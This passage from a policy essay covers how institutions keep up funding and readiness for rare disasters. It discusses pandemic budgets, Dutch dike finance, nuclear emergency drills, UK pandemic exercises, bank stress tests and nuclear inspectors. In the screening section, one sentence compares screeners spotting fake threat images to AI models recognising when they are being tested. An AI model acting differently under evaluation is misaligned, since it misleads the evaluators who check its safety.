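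Houston was worried about staffing and buildings. Other employers want the same engineers, and attracting them is "increasingly challenging". Many key structures date from the late 1940s, and the Idaho facility where scientists examine used reactor cores has been operating for more than 60 years. The scientists compare each core's condition with what its designers predicted, which can reveal a flaw long before it causes an accident. Without that work, Houston warned, the Navy might have to restrict its ships when problems arise. The replacement facility is still being designed, and the programme has to ask Congress for money every year.

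## Can a budget be protected from the quiet years?

Most organisations that guard against rare disasters have a weaker claim on public money than Naval Reactors. The usual proposal for protecting them is a ring-fenced budget, which a law or rule reserves for one purpose so that it is hard to cut or divert. American politicians have tried or debated nearly every kind of ring-fencing for pandemic preparedness since 2001, so pandemic funding is a useful case for studying how each kind works and how it fails.

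### Pandemic money since the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The following January, President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation for defense against bioterrorism. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, state and local laboratories hired staff and upgraded their equipment, but their spending surged only briefly.

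One grant programme from that period still exists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, uses it to pay health departments to keep laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans ready. Congress sets the amount each year. Trust for America's Health (2023), a non-profit that campaigns for public health funding, calculated that the grants lost about half their value after inflation between 2003 and 2023. Amounts for other years come from the group's 2020, 2025 and 2026 fact sheets, an award notice from the federal health department (HHS), and the association of local health officials (NACCHO, 2026).

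| Fiscal year | Circumstances | Preparedness grants to health departments |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | After the anthrax letters | $918 million |
| 2013 | Between H1N1 influenza and Ebola | $584 million (awards) |
| 2020 | COVID-19 arrives | $675 million |
| 2021 | Second year of COVID-19 | $695 million |
| 2022 | Third year of COVID-19 | $715 million |
| 2023 to 2026 | COVID-19 emergency ends | $735 million each year |
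| 2027 | President's request | $350 million |

Even COVID-19 raised these grants by only $60 million a year. Congress provided the large sums through one-off emergency laws, including about $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014 and far more for COVID-19. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward presidents for relief spending but hardly notice preparedness spending, and Congress has spent accordingly.

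Emergency money tends to arrive late, and a health department can't use it to fund permanent jobs. In February 2016 President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. While officials waited for Congress, which agreed to $1.1 billion at the end of September, they moved $589 million from other accounts, mostly unspent Ebola money. After COVID-19 the money stopped abruptly. *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025) reports that HHS terminated more than $12 billion in COVID-era grants to health departments, including grants that were by then paying for better laboratories and data systems.

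International donors have followed the same pattern on a larger scale. They gave poorer countries an estimated $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021, according to Think Global Health, which was less than 1 per cent of all health aid. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that support for the health response to COVID-19 came to $91.6 billion from 2020 to 2023. That is about fourteen times what donors gave for preparedness in the 32 years to 2021.

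### The position in late 2026

For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration proposed deep cuts to CDC, and Congress rejected most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) puts the agency's core funding at $9.2 billion, almost the same as the year before. For 2027 the administration has again asked for large cuts, including halving the state grants and abolishing the Hospital Preparedness Program, which prepares hospitals for mass casualties. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs the hospital program and the national medical stockpile, confirms the proposal to abolish the program.

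Congress seems likely to refuse again. In *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, the physician Jeremy Faust (2026) thought this was already clear in October. But KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) did not summarise the Senate committee's bill until seven weeks into the fiscal year.

A steady budget has not protected the CDC's capacity. Trust for America's Health reports in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in autumn 2024, a fall of roughly 28 per cent, although its budget had barely changed.

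ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, is the most detailed official estimate of what preparedness would cost. It covers vaccines, drugs, tests and stockpiles across four health agencies. The agencies' figures add up to a need of $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, against $20.0 billion if funding stays flat. (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from the news service CIDRAP, puts the need at $53.3 billion.) Most of the gap is at BARDA, the office that pays companies to develop medical countermeasures. Its budget would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

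These numbers are the agencies' estimates of what they need, made without considering competing priorities, and are not a request for money. An agency that can name any amount has little reason to name a small one. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan of action. Still, the agencies acknowledge that appropriations have never covered all their requirements, so the gap is at least long-standing.

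Congress requires ASPR to update this five-year plan, which states the cost of readiness, by 15 March every year. The previous edition appeared in March 2024, so the agency skipped 2025 and was four months late in 2026.

### What happens to an annual vote

Under annual appropriation, legislators must act every year to keep a programme going. They can also shrink it without voting to cut it, by freezing its grant while inflation reduces the grant's value. This accounts for much of the decline in the state grants after 2003.

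The executive can also decline to spend what Congress has voted. By 13 May 2026 HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress responded in the 2026 appropriation by writing the amounts for individual CDC programmes into law. Those amounts had previously appeared in an explanatory statement, which agencies were expected to follow but were not legally bound by. HHS must now also give the appropriations committees three days' notice before it ends a grant, which gives them time to object but leaves a health department little time to find other money.

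### A permanent fund and how Congress used it

Public health advocates had long wanted money that did not depend on the annual vote, and in 2010 the Affordable Care Act gave them the Prevention and Public Health Fund. Its money is mandatory, meaning the law that created the fund also appropriated an amount for every future year. The amount was to start at $500 million and reach $2 billion a year from 2015 on. The fund pays for prevention generally, from immunisation to anti-smoking campaigns, but also for disease surveillance and laboratory capacity.

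The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) shows three ways politicians got around the protection. The simplest was to reduce the promised amounts. Congress has amended the fund five times, mostly to offset other costs. The original law promised $15 billion over the first ten years. The amendments cut that to $9.05 billion, and automatic budget cuts reduced it further to about $8.6 billion. Legislators who need to show savings are tempted to cut large sums promised for future years, because doing so doesn't close any clinics right away.

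The second way was to stretch the fund's purpose. The health secretary originally decided how to spend the fund, and in 2013 she used $454 million, almost half of that year's money, to help people enrol in health insurance. HHS argued that insured people get more preventive care. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected, and from 2014 Congress allocated the money itself.

The third way is harder to see. Legislators can give an agency protected money and cut its ordinary appropriation by a similar amount. Between 2011 and 2023 the fund provided 7 to 13 per cent of CDC's core budget, yet after inflation that budget never exceeded its 2010 level. Such a swap occurred in 2026, when CDC received $212 million more from the fund than in 2025 and its ordinary health appropriation fell by $232 million. In the chronic disease programme, money from the fund rose by $208 million while the programme's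 total fell by $1 million.

The fund may have prevented deeper cuts to CDC, but nobody can say what Congress would have given the agency without it. The administration's last two budget requests proposed abolishing the fund, and it still existed in 2026, so a permanent appropriation evidently offers some protection. But it protects only one stream of money, and legislators can still lower CDC's total budget.

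### Lifting the ceiling

During the 2010s Congress placed legal caps on most annually voted spending. Under a cap, an extra dollar for disease surveillance has to come from something else, and Congress seldom makes that trade in a quiet year. In 2020 a group of public health advocates proposed a budget category called Health Defense Operations. Congress would list the programmes essential for detecting and stopping outbreaks and exempt their funding from the caps. Prevent Epidemics, an initiative that backs the idea, argues that caps limit annual appropriations and that politicians divert even mandatory funds once outbreaks leave the news.

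The model for the proposed health account was Overseas Contingency Operations, an account that Congress created for the wars after September 2001 and exempted from the spending caps. In *A Proposed "Health Defense Operations" Slush Fund Won't Protect U.S*, Boccia, Bogie and colleagues (2020) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated that precedent as the best reason to reject the new account. Congress's auditors had estimated in 2017 that nearly $50 billion a year from the war account paid for activities that would have continued in peacetime. Boccia and colleagues expected agencies to relabel ordinary health spending in the same way. They also pointed out that Congress could already exempt emergency money from the caps, and that the combined budgets of CDC and the National Institutes of Health had grown by 16.5 per cent after inflation between 2011 and 2020 without making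 the country ready for COVID-19.

The warning about relabelling is sound. The growth figure is less convincing, because the National Institutes of Health has a budget several times larger than CDC's and mostly funds research. CDC's own budget did not grow after inflation in those years, and by 2020 the state preparedness grants were far below their 2003 level. The existing emergency exemption also does little for readiness, because presidents and legislators normally use it after an outbreak has begun.

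The proposed exemption would free the spending from budget caps but wouldn't guarantee a minimum, so Congress would still have to vote for the money every year. In years without caps, the exemption would have no effect. Trust for America's Health was still asking for the exempt category in September 2026, six years after it was first proposed.

### Contracts, pools and fees

A government can also commit itself to a seller. Governments are almost the only buyers of smallpox vaccine, so companies will not develop such products unless they expect a buyer. In 2004 Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases under Project BioShield. Before the ten years were over, it had moved well over $1 billion of that to other purposes, including research. Congress now funds BioShield annually. It provided $850 million for 2026, which the administration wants to cut to $725 million.

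A signed contract is harder to undo than a fund, because the seller can sue and has a strong incentive to lobby. But contracts end and medicines expire. ASPR says the stockpile's budget has not kept up with the cost of the products BARDA has helped develop, and that some products without other customers may disappear. The seller's lobbying can also distort what the government buys. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that the stockpile had spent nearly half its annual budget on anthrax vaccines from one company for most of the previous decade. The stockpile ran short of masks when COVID-19 arrived.

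International pools spread the cost among countries, but usually depend on voluntary pledges. The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which donors set up in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. By the end of 2024 the fund had raised about $2 billion, including $700 million from the United States, and had awarded $855 million in grants to 47 projects. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) reports that donors had pledged $1 billion of the next $2 billion the fund wanted, and that $667 million of this came from the United States, which was then withdrawing from global health work. One government could therefore remove two-thirds of the pledged money by not paying. The paper also describes how Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, used its $500 million emergency fund to buy 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine in September 2024. Gavi could buy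 within days because it already held the cash.

A regulator can be funded by fees on the industry that creates the hazard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, so legislators save little by cutting it. Congress still votes on that budget, however, and can cut it anyway. The industry can also campaign against the fees, and a 2019 law caps the annual fee for each operating reactor. If reactors close, the regulator has fewer companies to charge but still has to cover its fixed costs.

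The payers may also influence how an agency spends the money. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 in return for faster decisions on new medicines. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend those fees on monitoring the safety of medicines already on sale, so it had to pay for that work from its ordinary budget.

Fees are of little use for funding pandemic preparedness, because there is no licence holder to charge for a new virus. CDC has total funding of $16.3 billion and collects about $2 million a year in fees, mainly from cruise lines for ship inspections and from respirator makers.

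### How the Dutch pay for their dikes

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the country's main flood defences are about 3,500 kilometres long. No one has died from the failure of a main sea or river defence since the storm of 1953, which killed 1,836 people. The country has kept spending on flood defence through most of that quiet period, and it combines several ways of protecting the budget.

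The oldest part of the Dutch system is the water boards, regional governments that date back to the Middle Ages and deal only with water. Residents elect most of the members every four years, and the 21 boards levy their own taxes, worth more than €3 billion a year, for flood defence, drainage and sewage treatment. The boards cannot spend this money on schools or hospitals, so flood defence does not have to compete with them for funding. This protection does not depend on high voter turnout. Only about a quarter of voters took part in 2008, when voting was by post. Turnout rose to around half after the government moved the vote to the same day as provincial elections.

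Local taxes were not enough in 1953. The country then had some 2,500 boards, many of them small and poor, and the government engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that dikes in the south-west were too low. After the flood, a national commission asked how high the dikes ought to be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out an answer that he published in 1956. In its simplest form, raising a dike by a height h costs k for each metre. If p₀ is the present chance of a flood in any year, the extra height reduces it to p₀·exp(−αh), where α describes how quickly extreme water levels become rarer with height. A flood would cause damage V, and r is the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. The total to minimise is

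k·h + V·p₀·exp(−αh)/r.

The best height is the one at which another metre would cost as much as it saves, and the remaining yearly chance of a flood is then

p = k·r/(α·V).

The more a dike protects, the smaller the acceptable chance of a flood. The formula for that chance does not include the number of years since the last flood. Another quiet year slightly changes the estimate of how often extreme water levels occur, but it is not a reason to lower the dike.

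The Dutch still fell behind on strengthening their dikes. Residents along the rivers fought schemes that would have destroyed houses and old landscapes, and progress was slow until 1995, when high water forced about 250,000 people to evacuate. The dikes held, and the next year a law set protection standards for every main flood defence and required regular assessments of whether each one met them.

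The present standards, which date from 2017, specify a yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. They are meant to ensure that by 2050 nobody behind the main defences has a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The water boards and the national water agency must assess every stretch once in twelve years. A stretch that fails the assessment qualifies for a strengthening programme that ranks projects by urgency. The national government pays half of the programme's costs and the boards together pay the other half. The board that owns the dike normally covers only 10 per cent of its own project, and the rest comes from this shared fund. A board therefore has little reason to hide a weak dike, and may have some reason to exaggerate the weakness.

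The national share comes from the Delta Fund, which opened in 2013. The Dutch created it on the 2008 advice of a second commission, without a new disaster of their own. The fund holds more than €1 billion in a typical year and can carry unspent money forward, and its published budget extends about fourteen years ahead. A Delta Commissioner, who is somewhat independent of the ministries, proposes a programme of work every September alongside the national budget. The first commissioner, Wim Kuijken, served under four governments between 2010 and 2018.

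The fund is less independent than it looks. The 2008 commission wanted to finance it with loans and part of the country's natural gas revenue, but the government chose to use the ordinary budget, and parliament votes on the fund every year. The fund also pays for freshwater supply and water quality, so dikes have to compete with these for money. In 2011, when the government was looking for savings, it got the water boards to take over part of the cost of strengthening the main defences, which the state had paid in full. Funding for the dikes was maintained because the boards could raise taxes.

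The assessments found that in 2011 about a third of the main defences fell short of the standards then in force. The first full round under the stricter 2017 standards ended in 2022, and estimates of the length that needs strengthening by 2050 now range from about 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, or around half the network. Costs have risen faster than the money set aside, which puts the 2050 date in doubt. Failing a standard designed for 2050 does not mean that a dike is about to collapse. But the assessments identified which dikes were weak, which 73 years without a deadly failure did not. By the 3/n rule, that record would only rule out a rate of deadly failures above roughly one in 24 years.

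### The case against protecting money

Protecting a budget can also protect wasteful spending. The war account and the anthrax vaccine purchases both funded things that a sceptical legislator might have stopped. The Trump administration likewise objects to hospital preparedness funding as wasteful. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund 'wasteful'* (2025) describes the objection and notes that both Texas and California rely on the programme, whose main grants came to $240 million in 2026, according to ASPR's operating plan. The dispute is hard to settle because a hospital that prepares for a disaster that never comes has no result to show. Even COVID-19 did not settle it, since Think Global Health cites comparisons between countries in which standard measures of preparedness, such as healthcare capacity, had no meaningful link to how countries fared, while trust in government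 did.

Protection also takes choices away from people elected later. The economist Eugene Steuerle calculated that in 2009, for the first time, earlier laws had committed every dollar of American federal revenue before Congress voted on anything that year. Each new permanent fund adds to that problem, and its supporters cannot know whether their hazard will still deserve priority in thirty years. Later legislatures rarely lose all choice, because they can usually cut or repeal such a fund, but the easier that is, the less protection the fund provides. Congress, for example, has repeatedly cut the prevention fund.

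The Dutch arrangement avoids part of this dilemma because parliament still votes on the budget, but does so with the dikes' test results published. A minister who cuts the Delta Fund leaves identifiable dikes below a legal standard, with people living behind them. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters ignore prevention mainly because they never hear about it, and a list of failing dikes tells them where it is needed. Testing also limits waste, since dikes that pass don't qualify for strengthening money.

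This works because engineers can measure a dike's height, sample the soil beneath it and calculate its chance of failing. Pandemic agencies have no comparable test. ASPR can list what it would like to buy, but it cannot tell Congress how much each billion dollars would reduce the likelihood of another pandemic or the damage it would do. Without that estimate, legislators have little way to tell whether the agency is asking for more than it needs.

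## Do compulsory exercises keep a capability alive?

An exercise is the closest thing a pandemic agency has to the Dutch dike assessment. Officials act out an emergency while observers watch how they cope and record what goes wrong. Governments often make exercises compulsory because more urgent work could otherwise displace them in quiet years.

Exercises can keep people in practice, expose gaps in a plan and remind leaders that the hazard exists, but an exercise that does the first well may do the others badly. Practice has to be frequent because skills fade. People trained in resuscitation lose much of their skill within months. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of many trained skills and found that performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without use. A national exercise every few years cannot keep anyone in practice,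 and the UK government's *Exercising best practice guidance* says that exercises should support other training, not replace it. To expose gaps, a scenario has to be hard enough that the players fail, and the resulting report will be embarrassing. An exercise reminds only the leaders who take part, so its effect is lost when they leave office.

### A rehearsed accident every two years

In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring American nuclear power plants to hold regular emergency exercises. It first required one every year, and later one every two years. The company that runs the plant takes part, along with the state and local governments responsible for people living within about ten miles.

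The company's planners write the scenario with their state and local counterparts, and federal officials review it in advance, but the players do not see it. Scenarios used to typically end in a large release of radiation, and the NRC worried that crews were learning to expect one. Since 2011 it has required more variety over an eight-year cycle, including an armed attack, an accident that worsens quickly and one with little or no release.

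On the day of the exercise, operators work through the accident in a control room simulator. As conditions worsen, they have 15 minutes to choose the correct emergency class from four and another 15 to notify the state and counties. They also recommend whether nearby residents should shelter or leave. County officials open their emergency centres and decide what to tell the public, but they don't actually ask residents to leave. Field teams practise measuring radiation.

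The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the state and counties against published criteria, most of which come from its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (2002). FEMA (1998) wrote that it judged each site mainly on these exercises. The NRC's inspectors watch the company, but they focus on whether it identifies the mistakes they saw in its own critique afterwards, so hiding a weakness is riskier than admitting it, as in Naval Reactors' audits. The NRC also tracks how often crews classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protection correctly and on time. If the success rate over two years of drills and exercises falls below 90 per cent, the NRC carries out extra inspections at the plant.

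A county that makes an error serious enough to cast doubt on whether it could protect residents normally has to correct it within 120 days, often by repeating that part of the exercise. It can leave lesser errors until the next exercise. If emergency preparedness around a plant is inadequate and nobody fixes it within four months, the NRC can shut the reactor. In 1983 the NRC threatened to close Indian Point, north of New York City, over weak planning in the surrounding counties, then voted three to two to let it keep running. The NRC appears never to have closed an operating plant over a failed exercise, but the threat gives companies a reason to help nearby counties prepare.

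The scores show that crews stay good at the tasks the NRC measures. It is harder to know how the whole emergency system would perform, because no American plant has had an emergency of the highest class since 1979. Part of the system worked in December 1982, when a chemical tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, and officials used plans written for a nearby nuclear plant to help evacuate about 17,000 people.

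These rules may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing, and Power Magazine lists emergency preparedness among the proposal's 17 measures. The NRC has already decided to loosen its control of a separate exercise, in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, according to ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. During the 1990s the attackers exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, although the plants had months of warning. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that companies will lead the drills from 2028. A company that runs its own drill has little reason to choose an attack that its guards might fail to stop.

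### Britain rehearses a pandemic

The Winter Willow exercise began on 30 January 2007, when officials at a tabletop meeting of the British government's emergency committee dealt with the imaginary first cases of pandemic influenza. For several days in February, organisations across the country acted out a later stage, in which the virus was widespread. According to its summary, the exercise was somewhat artificial (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). In the foreword to the full report, the Health Secretary promised that the lessons would change plans and wrote that the UK was "clearly leading the way" in planning for pandemic influenza (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

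The next big influenza exercise, Cygnus, ran for three days in October 2016. Its official report, the UK government's *Annex B*, covers local emergency planners, the health service and all four national governments. It found preparedness "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. A table from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists four main lessons. The country needed a single document, called a Pandemic Concept of Operations, explaining how the response would work. It also needed emergency legislation, a better idea of how the public would react, and the capacity to move resources quickly to where they were short.

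Cygnus exposed gaps, but the government was slow to close them. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* says the follow-up was two years behind schedule by 2019, when planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union delayed it further. By June 2020 the government had completed eight of the 22 recommendations, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Peters, in the local government magazine *The MJ*, reports evidence to the Inquiry that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government. The Cygnus report became public only in October 2020. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary during the exercise, moved to another post in 2018.

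Two of the lessons show the effects of the delay. Officials drafted a pandemic bill, and a progress table from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that it became the first basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed within days. The UK government (2026) now accepts that the powers in the draft were insufficient. Work on the Concept of Operations stopped for the no-deal planning, and the Cabinet Office produced a central version only in 2025, nine years after Cygnus.

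Clear roles and spare capacity would have helped with both COVID-19 and the influenza that Cygnus rehearsed, although the two diseases behaved differently. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, Alice, had simulated a coronavirus outbreak and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) has a section headed "A lack of action". The Inquiry's *About this module* calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* also calls for a public report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months stating who would do what. Under those rules, an action plan for Cygnus would have been public by April 2017, and by 2019 anyone could have seen how late the work was. In her statement on the *Module 1 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, called a single,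 independent statutory body for preparedness her most important recommendation. Such a body could keep asking about lessons that had not been acted on after the ministers who heard them had left.

Exercise Pegasus followed in autumn 2025, the first exercise of its kind in nearly a decade according to Marsh's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the virus was chosen so that planners would not simply prepare for the last pandemic again. About 6,000 professionals took part in each of three phases, a minister says in Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026).

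The exercise's live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to Dalton (2025) in *Disease Control*. Thirteen months later there was still no full report, which the UK government promises for winter 2026 in its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). The North American electricity industry also held a large exercise in November 2025, and it released the lessons on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Ministers could argue that the UK exercise was unfinished until its recovery phase, planned for summer 2026.

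The government's March 2026 strategy included some early findings. The main one was that people, especially in local bodies, needed to know more clearly who decides what. Cygnus's first lesson had been much the same. In a January debate on Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer said that local planning forums lacked the money to keep staff trained. The strategy sets some deadlines, including March 2027 for a new draft pandemic bill. But it relies on existing government machinery to check progress, and the health department keeps the lead role. Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records a question about whether that meant rejecting the Inquiry's advice. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) said the government "appears complacent".

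### Tests hidden in ordinary work

Almost no airport screeners will ever see a real bomb, so many X-ray scanners use threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial, or that they missed it. This gives screeners practice and immediate feedback, and makes threats seem less rare.

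The best evidence that this should help comes from the laboratory, where Becker and colleagues' extra targets raised detection without adding false alarms. The effect at airports is harder to measure because there are too few real bombs to count. Researchers have mostly used projection scores to measure the effects of other things, such as computer training, which Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues showed in 2007 had improved screeners' detection at work. High scores may also partly reflect screeners' familiarity with the stock of images. If the false images look pasted in, screeners can learn to spot the pasting. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a model recognises a test.

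Covert testers avoid this by carrying real items through the checkpoint. American screeners missed 13 per cent of the test items in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The head of the screening agency lost his post and the agency retrained its staff, but two years later the reported failure rate was still around 80 per cent.

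These figures overstate an ordinary smuggler's chance of success, because the testers know the system's weak points. They also include failures outside X-ray screening, such as in pat-downs, which projected images cannot train screeners to do. In one of the 2015 tests, an investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

More frequent testing may help. In results that *USA Today* published in 2007, airport screeners missed about 75 per cent of fake bombs at Los Angeles and 60 per cent at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20 per cent at San Francisco, where testers had made about twice as many attempts. San Francisco also used a private contractor, so it is unclear how much of the difference, if any, was due to testing.

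Hospitals can use the same method. In 2015 and 2016, New York City health officials sent actors with symptoms of measles or a dangerous coronavirus into 49 emergency departments, and staff masked and isolated them in 78 per cent of 95 visits. *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (2026), a post quoting Ars Technica, describes a newer study in which actors visited 73 health facilities, 40 per cent of which failed. Such visits cost very little and can reveal gaps that a tabletop exercise would probably not find, such as a receptionist missing a patient's rash.

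### An annual test with money attached

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve began testing large American banks against an imaginary recession every year. It publishes a scenario, typically with unemployment around 10 per cent and steep falls in share and property prices, and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. Since 2020 the result has directly affected how much capital the bank must hold. A bank that does badly may therefore have to hold more capital, and may pay its shareholders less, in a year when nothing has gone wrong, which is a more direct cost than most other exercises impose.

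Banks have learned what to expect from stress tests. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so the second test added little information. In 2020 Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues reported that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did before the test, then let them fall afterwards.

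Some of this fitting is harmless, since a bank that holds more capital all year to pass is safer in a recession. But the bank may still be vulnerable to risks the scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It had not yet entered the stress tests, but they would not have exposed its main weakness because recent scenarios had assumed falling rates.

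In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models in full and taking comments on scenarios before using them. Banks had complained, with some reason, that secret models made their capital requirements unpredictable. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, objected that openness would make the test easier to game. The stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a discouraging precedent, because their regulator published every detail of it and then failed to update the model. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen showed in 2015 that the model badly underestimated mortgage defaults. Both companies still passed the test shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

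### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events they have hardly experienced, and make them plausible by comparing those events to familiar ones. The plans reassure the public, and often the planners, that experts have the danger under control. Clarke did not think the planners were usually lying.

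One of his cases was the oil spill response plan for Prince William Sound, Alaska. Under the plan, equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the response barge was out of service and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive.

Another was the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The county and the state refused to cooperate because they believed that nobody could evacuate the area in time, so the company planned to use its own employees instead. An exercise tested the plan in February 1986, and two years later a licensing board ruled that it had revealed fundamental flaws. Shoreham never operated commercially. Local opposition did at least as much as the exercise to stop the plant, but the exercise documented failures in a plan that people had previously only doubted, which is more than one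 would expect from Clarke's argument.

His criticism still applies to the part of nuclear planning that nobody rehearses, the public's response. During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That advice covered about 3,500 people, but roughly 140,000 left. The biennial exercises test whether officials can issue the right advice, but planners still have to estimate how the public will respond.

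The British influenza strategy of 2011 fits Clarke's description better than anything in the American nuclear regime. Cygnus showed in 2016 that the country's preparedness was inadequate, yet the strategy stayed in place until March 2026. Because the report was secret, the public and most local officials could keep believing in the plan. Covert tests are the hardest to fit to his theory, because an agency that misses 67 of 70 weapons will struggle to reassure the public once the figure leaks. Whether Pegasus fits depends largely on whether the government publishes an action plan that outsiders can check before 2028, when the next exercise would be due under the Inquiry's timetable.

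## What does an independent inspectorate add, and how does it decay?

An exercise tests an organisation for a few days, usually on dates it has known for months. An inspectorate, a body with legal power to examine an operator and require changes, can also observe ordinary working days. Its inspectors are not responsible for production, so they don't face the direct conflict between production and protection that Reason described. But they go through the same long periods without incidents as the operator, and they depend on politicians for their powers.

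### What makes an inspector independent

Lawmakers who want an independent inspectorate must decide who appoints and removes its heads, who pays for inspections and who chooses the inspector for each site. They must also decide when inspectors may enter, whether they can stop operations, how much technical skill they need and what they publish. An inspectorate can fail because of one weak part even if most of the others are well designed.

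The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Until 2026 the law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Under NRC rules, each plant pays for the hours inspectors spend on it, but cannot choose its inspectors or withhold the fee over their findings. Inspectors can go wherever regular employees can, and employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Naval Reactors' field staff could stop a job in a shipyard, but an NRC inspector who sees something dangerous cannot shut the reactor and has to persuade the agency to issue an order. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, except for security details.

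At least two resident inspectors are stationed permanently at each plant. They walk around it, watch the control room and read the operator's fault reports, while specialists from regional offices visit for deeper inspections. The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) reports that, after a trial in the mid-1970s, the agency compared five arrangements, from visits by regional staff to an inspector always present in the control room. The agency chose full-time inspectors on site and sent out the first 20 in fiscal year 1978.

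Congress worried that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier ties to people there, according to *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). The NRC also limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit began at three years and rose to five in 1981. The NRC dropped it in 1984, after the GAO, Congress's auditor, objected that inspectors needed one or two years to get to know a plant and that forced moves would drive experienced people out. It restored the five-year limit in 1988, started moving to seven years in 1998, and approved ten in *Staff Requirements* (2025).

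The cost of moving people seems to have influenced these changes at least as much as evidence about objectivity. Mortgage rates were high in 1981, the move to seven years was meant to save $1.75 million, and the agency chose ten years because it could not fill the posts. Nobody appears to have measured how long an inspector stays objective. The limit probably mattered little for most residents in 1997. Junior residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1, and 22 per cent of residents had left the programme in the past year. By the GAO's estimate, many were still learning their plant.

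### Experiments with auditors and inspectors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often paying less than honest testing would have cost. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. At 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

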